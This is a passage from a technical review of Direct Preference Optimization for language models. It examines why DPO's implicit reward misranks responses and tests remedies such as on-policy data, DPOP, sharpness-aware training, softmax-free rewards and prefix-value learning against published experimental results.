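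If displacement causes the wrong rankings, the implicit reward's extra errors should appear as the chosen responses lose probability, and most should come from overrating answers that the DPO model has begun to write. If reliance on tokens is the cause, the implicit reward should misrank rewordings even at points in training where the chosen responses have gained probability. The explicit reward serves as a control because it cannot suffer displacement, and errors that both rewards make would suggest a problem in the comparisons themselves.

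## What the remedies show about the cause

Researchers have tried to repair DPO by changing its training pairs, its loss and the way it computes the reward. These repairs can test explanations of the failure, because each explanation implies that some repairs should work better than others. Few of the papers state such predictions outright, but most of the predictions follow from the mechanisms the papers propose. In the table, "on-policy" pairs again contain responses generated by the model being trained.

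| Account | On-policy pairs | Term that supports the chosen response | Reward without a softmax | Sharpness-aware training | Prefix-value learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen responses are undetermined | Help, by covering what the model writes | Stops displacement, leaves unseen rankings open | No help | No clear prediction | Helps with unfinished responses |
| Pushing down unlikely responses squeezes probability | Help | Treats the symptom | Helps | Helps | Little help |
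| Similar pairs drag each other down | May hurt | Stops displacement | Little help | No clear prediction | Little help |
| The reward learns tokens | Help with the model's own wording | No help with rankings | Partial help | No clear prediction | Little help |
| The model cannot express the true reward | Change which errors it makes | No help with rankings | Helps if the new score is more flexible | No help | Changes which errors it makes |
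| Generating is harder than judging | Help writing more than judging | No help with rankings | Helps with rankings | No clear prediction | Little help |

Three remedies are each based directly on one explanation of the failure: PRO's anchor for unlabelled responses, filtering by CHES score, and AuxDPO, which Gopalan presents as a fix for misspecification. All three improved results, but each could have worked for reasons other than the proposed one.

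### Training on the model's own responses

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) made much of the early case for on-policy data. In one set of tests, language models had to learn to write either very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, or responses of average length. DPO on fresh samples learned faster and ended better than both ordinary DPO and PPO when the target was short responses, but all the methods did about equally well when it was average length. A reward model trained on the original comparisons labelled the fresh samples, so the advantage did not come from new human judgements. Yan and colleagues also found that on-policy DPO worked better, and they cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues as agreeing.

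Later work found exceptions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback responses or the model's own responses in each round. A preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates as percentages.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
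|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

On-policy data always worked better than off-policy data for Llama-3, which had already been through preference training. For Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, on-policy data worked better only after a round of training on off-policy data. Phi-2 always did worse with on-policy data. Sun and colleagues propose that models first need diverse responses and later need good ones.

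If the main problem were pushing down unlikely responses, the model's own responses should have been the safer choice for all three models. Missing comparisons would explain the results better, since a weak model's samples may include no good answer to learn from. But these runs changed both the source and the quality of the responses.

Pan and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the data's source from that of its quality. When they held the average quality of the chosen responses fixed at a high level, making 10 per cent of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent. With poor chosen responses, the win rate rose only from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent. Source therefore seems to matter beyond the quality of the chosen responses. However, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell by about two points in the high-quality runs.

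They also prove a result that suggests another reason why on-policy data works. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and each rejected response is a fresh random sample from the current model. The average gradient of such a sample's log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

When rejected responses are on-policy and margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the downward pushes on rejected responses cancel on average. DPO then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The first correction from the changing weights is a KL penalty on drift from the reference model. Song and colleagues had to add this penalty to offline DPO explicitly in HyPO. On-policy rejected responses may therefore help because they change the effective loss, even if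 they provide little information about which responses are good.

The approximation gets worse as margins grow, and it does not cover the common practice of rejecting the worst of several samples, but the experimental results are consistent with it. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 37.6 per cent, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses and 36.5 for offline DPO with the worst available rejected responses. Most of the gain therefore did not require training against rejected responses. The offline rejected responses did seem to help on IFEval, where offline DPO scored 77.4 and supervised fine-tuning scored 74.1.

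On-policy data does not reliably stop chosen responses from losing probability. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the models had written both responses in every pair, and displacement was still severe. In a small artificial task that Tajwar and colleagues ran, both responses came from the reference model, and IPO made the chosen responses more likely with few prompts but less likely with many. These results suggest that unlikely rejected responses are not the sole cause of displacement. Interference through shared parameters fits them better. In Tajwar and colleagues' full-sized runs, chosen responses became less likely for Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and more likely for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. They attribute the difference to UltraFeedback's more distinct responses and the larger model, but they changed both at once, so the runs don't show how much each contributed.

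Repeated on-policy training has its own risks. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse IPO and extend the main results to DPO. Under IPO, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its average win rate against the sampled responses. Suppose response A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time, and B beats C 90 per cent of the time. If sampling is uniform, B has the highest average win rate, 0.60 against A's 0.57, even though A usually beats B. If A and B each make up 45 per cent of the samples, A has the highest average. The misspecification account also predicts that changing the mix of comparisons can reverse a ranking. In this example, the ranking reverses even though the model can express any policy, because no single score per response can reproduce these preferences. Such a reversal in a language model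 would therefore not prove that the model lacked capacity.

When each round samples from the latest model, circular preferences can make the policy swing between responses indefinitely. This happens with three responses in a cycle, each beating the next 70 per cent of the time, when the reference model is fixed and the KL coefficient is 0.1. Drawing half the samples from a fixed uniform source makes the balanced policy stable. With strongly consistent preferences, the policy can instead collapse onto one response. The experiments simulated these updates on four-response preference tables built from human ratings and did not train language models.

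None of these studies tested whether on-policy data makes the implicit reward rank unfamiliar responses better. Their gains are in generated text.

### Holding up the chosen response

DPOP, from Pal and colleagues' paper of February 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)-\lambda\beta\max\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

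For the prompt with one chosen, one rejected and one unseen response, the reference probabilities were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and policies A and B both had a DPO loss of 0.585. Under DPOP with $\lambda=5$, policy A keeps that loss, while policy B, which cut the probability of the chosen response to 0.10, has a loss of 0.951. But a third policy, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.04 and 0.56, also has a loss of 0.585 and no penalty. Its implicit reward is zero for the chosen response and 0.103 for the unseen one. DPOP can therefore prevent displacement completely and still leave an unseen response ranked first by implicit reward.

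In two experiments, doing better on one measure did not always mean doing better on another. In Gopalan and colleagues' tests, DPOP answered more exam questions correctly than DPO but was better at ranking pairs by raw probability in only five of eight comparisons. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a supervised term reversed displacement and CHES filtering did not, yet CHES filtering raised refusals more.

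*DPO-Shift* supports the chosen response indirectly by multiplying the rejected response's reward by a factor $f$ below one. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, one step changes the chosen log-probability and the margin, relative to DPO, in proportion to

$$(1-f)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-f)\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Yang and colleagues measured both quantities with a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs. The first was positive for 71.4 per cent of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7 per cent, so supporting the chosen response usually reduces the margin. The first figure is direct evidence for the view that lowering the likelihood of one response in a pair tends to lower the other's. It does not show how often displacement results, which requires $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ to exceed $\|g_w\|^2$. For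 one choice of $f$, the chosen responses became more likely than under DPO, and ranking accuracy fell only slightly. Yang and colleagues recommend values close to 1. They also report better generated text, which suggests that supporting the likelihood of chosen responses can improve generation without improving ranking.

Yan and colleagues claimed in an early version of their paper that IPO and SLiC avoid DPO's instability because their losses have a different form. Later work found over-optimisation under all three losses, which gives this claim little support.

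### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware training changes the optimiser but not the data or the reward. Before each update, it moves the weights a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Luo and colleagues move only the output layer, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to training time. In their simplified model, the method adds a correction proportional to the square of the curvature, so the correction is strongest where squeezing grows fastest.

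At the first token where two responses differ, DPO raises the logit of the preferred response's token and lowers the logit of the rejected response's token. Moving the output weights to raise the loss brings these logits closer together, which increases the weight DPO gives the pair but doesn't change the direction of its update to the logits. The correction can therefore counter squeezing only at later tokens, where the contexts differ.

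Unusually, Luo and colleagues looked at all three outcomes, though not in one model. Chosen responses became more likely in GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. Mistral-7B ranked held-out UltraFeedback pairs more accurately at all three values of $\rho$ they tried. The quality of text also improved:

| Model and test | DPO | With sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF, wins against chosen responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
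| Pythia-2.8B, Reddit summaries, wins against chosen responses | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |

The Pythia figures use the best of several values of $\rho$. At $10^{-3}$, wins on Reddit summaries fell to 29.9 per cent.

They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. DPO lowered refusals on the training prompts from 80.5 to 77.0 per cent, while sharpness-aware training raised them to 81.4. DPO's drop was far smaller than the 26 points that Razin and colleagues had seen with the same model, so this was an easy case to fix. On held-out prompts, the percentages correspond to 46 refusals out of 65 with DPO and 49 with sharpness-aware training. Filtering out half the pairs by CHES score gave 51, and combining both methods gave 57. If the two remedies addressed the same problem, each should have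 added less when combined with the other, but on these small samples each added more.

The improvement fits the squeezing account but is weak evidence for it. This kind of training also improves ordinary supervised learning, where the loss doesn't push responses down. In Mistral-7B, it lowered a measure of the loss's overall curvature by 11 per cent, which may help generalisation for reasons unrelated to squeezing. Luo and colleagues don't report applying the same optimiser to an explicit reward model, or to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, either of which would help to separate these effects.

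### Removing the softmax

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes computing the implicit reward without the softmax, and reports that this makes the reward more effective. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all logits, so the simplest version of this change adds up only the logits. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) interprets a logit as an estimate of expected future reward after choosing a token, and the subtracted term as the value of the text before that choice. Under this interpretation, removing the softmax removes a baseline at every token.

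Razin and colleagues' formula for how training on one response changes the reward of another describes the effect more precisely. If hidden representations are held fixed, the coefficient for two tokens becomes 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. When training raises "blot", the coefficient for its synonym "dab" therefore goes from −0.48 to 0. A paraphrase no longer loses reward through its synonyms, but it still gains nothing from them. For one-token answers to the same prompt, nothing changes, because the subtracted term already cancels in the margin. The implicit reward should therefore still rely on specific tokens, but less strongly.

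The change could help further by letting the new score express judgements that have no effect on what the model writes. Adding the same vector $c$ to every unembedding leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but adds $\sum_k\langle c,h_k\rangle$ to the new score, where $h_k$ is the hidden representation before the $k$-th token. This sum is an explicit linear reward over the whole response. If the implicit reward fails because generation is difficult, separating the score from generation in this way should help.

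An improvement in ranking fits at least three explanations. Squeezing is one of them, because with this remedy, raising one token's score no longer lowers the others'. Testing on reworded answers would be more informative. If accuracy rose as much on those as on ordinary test pairs, competition between tokens would look like the main problem. The likelihood of the chosen response no longer directly tests this remedy, since the score can rise without any change in probability.

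### Learning the value of unfinished responses

Prefix-value learning uses DPO's probability ratio but trains it differently. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) start by observing that DPO constrains only the total reward of a response. If the total for a three-step solution is 3, the steps could contribute 1 each, or 5, −1 and −1, with the same loss. DPO therefore leaves the scores of individual steps undetermined, even for responses in the training data.

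Their model gives the first $t$ tokens of a response the score

$$\bar v(t)=\frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

Training raises this score at every token of a solution that reaches a correct answer and lowers it at every token of one that fails. An opening that often leads to a correct answer gets mostly positive labels, so its score comes to reflect how likely it is to lead to one.

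The tests compared this reward with DPO's and with Q-RM, an explicit reward model. The first used each reward to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by the same model that wrote the training data. The second, ProcessBench, used each to locate errors in solutions with an unfamiliar format. The table gives average accuracy for the first test and average F1 score for the second.

| Model | Choosing, DPO | Choosing, prefix-value | Choosing, Q-RM | Errors, DPO | Errors, prefix-value | Errors, Q-RM |
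|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 27.8 | 39.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 47.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.7 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 | 37.7 |

A reward that depends on the same token probabilities matched or beat an explicit one on unfamiliar solutions. Among the remedies, this is the best evidence that the probability ratio does not cause the failure by itself, and it counts against any strong claim that such rewards must generalise badly. Absolute labels alone do not explain the result, because an older implicit reward that was trained on them only at the end of each solution scored 25.4 on error location with Qwen3-0.6B, below DPO.

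However, the second test changed the task along with the format. DPO was not trained to score unfinished solutions, so the large gains may come from training for the tested task. Gao and colleagues' variations are consistent with this explanation. With Qwen3-0.6B, giving more weight to early tokens improved error location from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered accuracy at choosing solutions to one of the mathematics sets from 45.2 to 43.1. Giving more weight to late tokens had the opposite effects. The method also divides by length and uses a minimum margin, and either could contribute to the gains. Using each reward to rank complete solutions in the unfamiliar format would separate the effect of format from that of task.

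Adding the new reward to a reinforcement learning method that already checked final answers also raised average accuracy on mathematics tests for all four models, from 14.5 to 16.3 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B and from 33.5 to 36.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B. DPO's implicit reward raised accuracy for two of the models and lowered it for the other two. Gao and colleagues do not report likelihood displacement. Their loss should oppose it, since it penalises the model when the probability of a correct solution falls below the reference model's.

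### A common test

Researchers have mostly evaluated the remedies on different tests, so it is hard to use the results to rank the explanations for the failure. One useful experiment would train copies of the same language model on the same preference pairs, using DPO, DPOP, sharpness-aware training, a softmax-free reward and prefix-value learning, alongside an explicit reward model. Prefix-value learning would need to be adapted to preferences, because ordinary chat responses have no verified outcome.

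All six could then rank rewordings, translations and answers in unfamiliar styles. Zhou and Li's benchmark would suit the test of unfamiliar styles. The DPO-trained Tülu 3 model scored between 54 and 56 per cent on its chat, writing, reasoning and safety items, so its weakness there extends across subjects. A second set of runs could replace the off-policy pairs with on-policy ones that an independent judge had scored as equally good. If DPOP kept the chosen responses likely but ranked rewordings no better than DPO did, displacement could not be the main cause of those errors. If the softmax-free reward closed the gap with the explicit reward, capacity and scarce data would be less plausible causes, because the model and the pairs would be the same.
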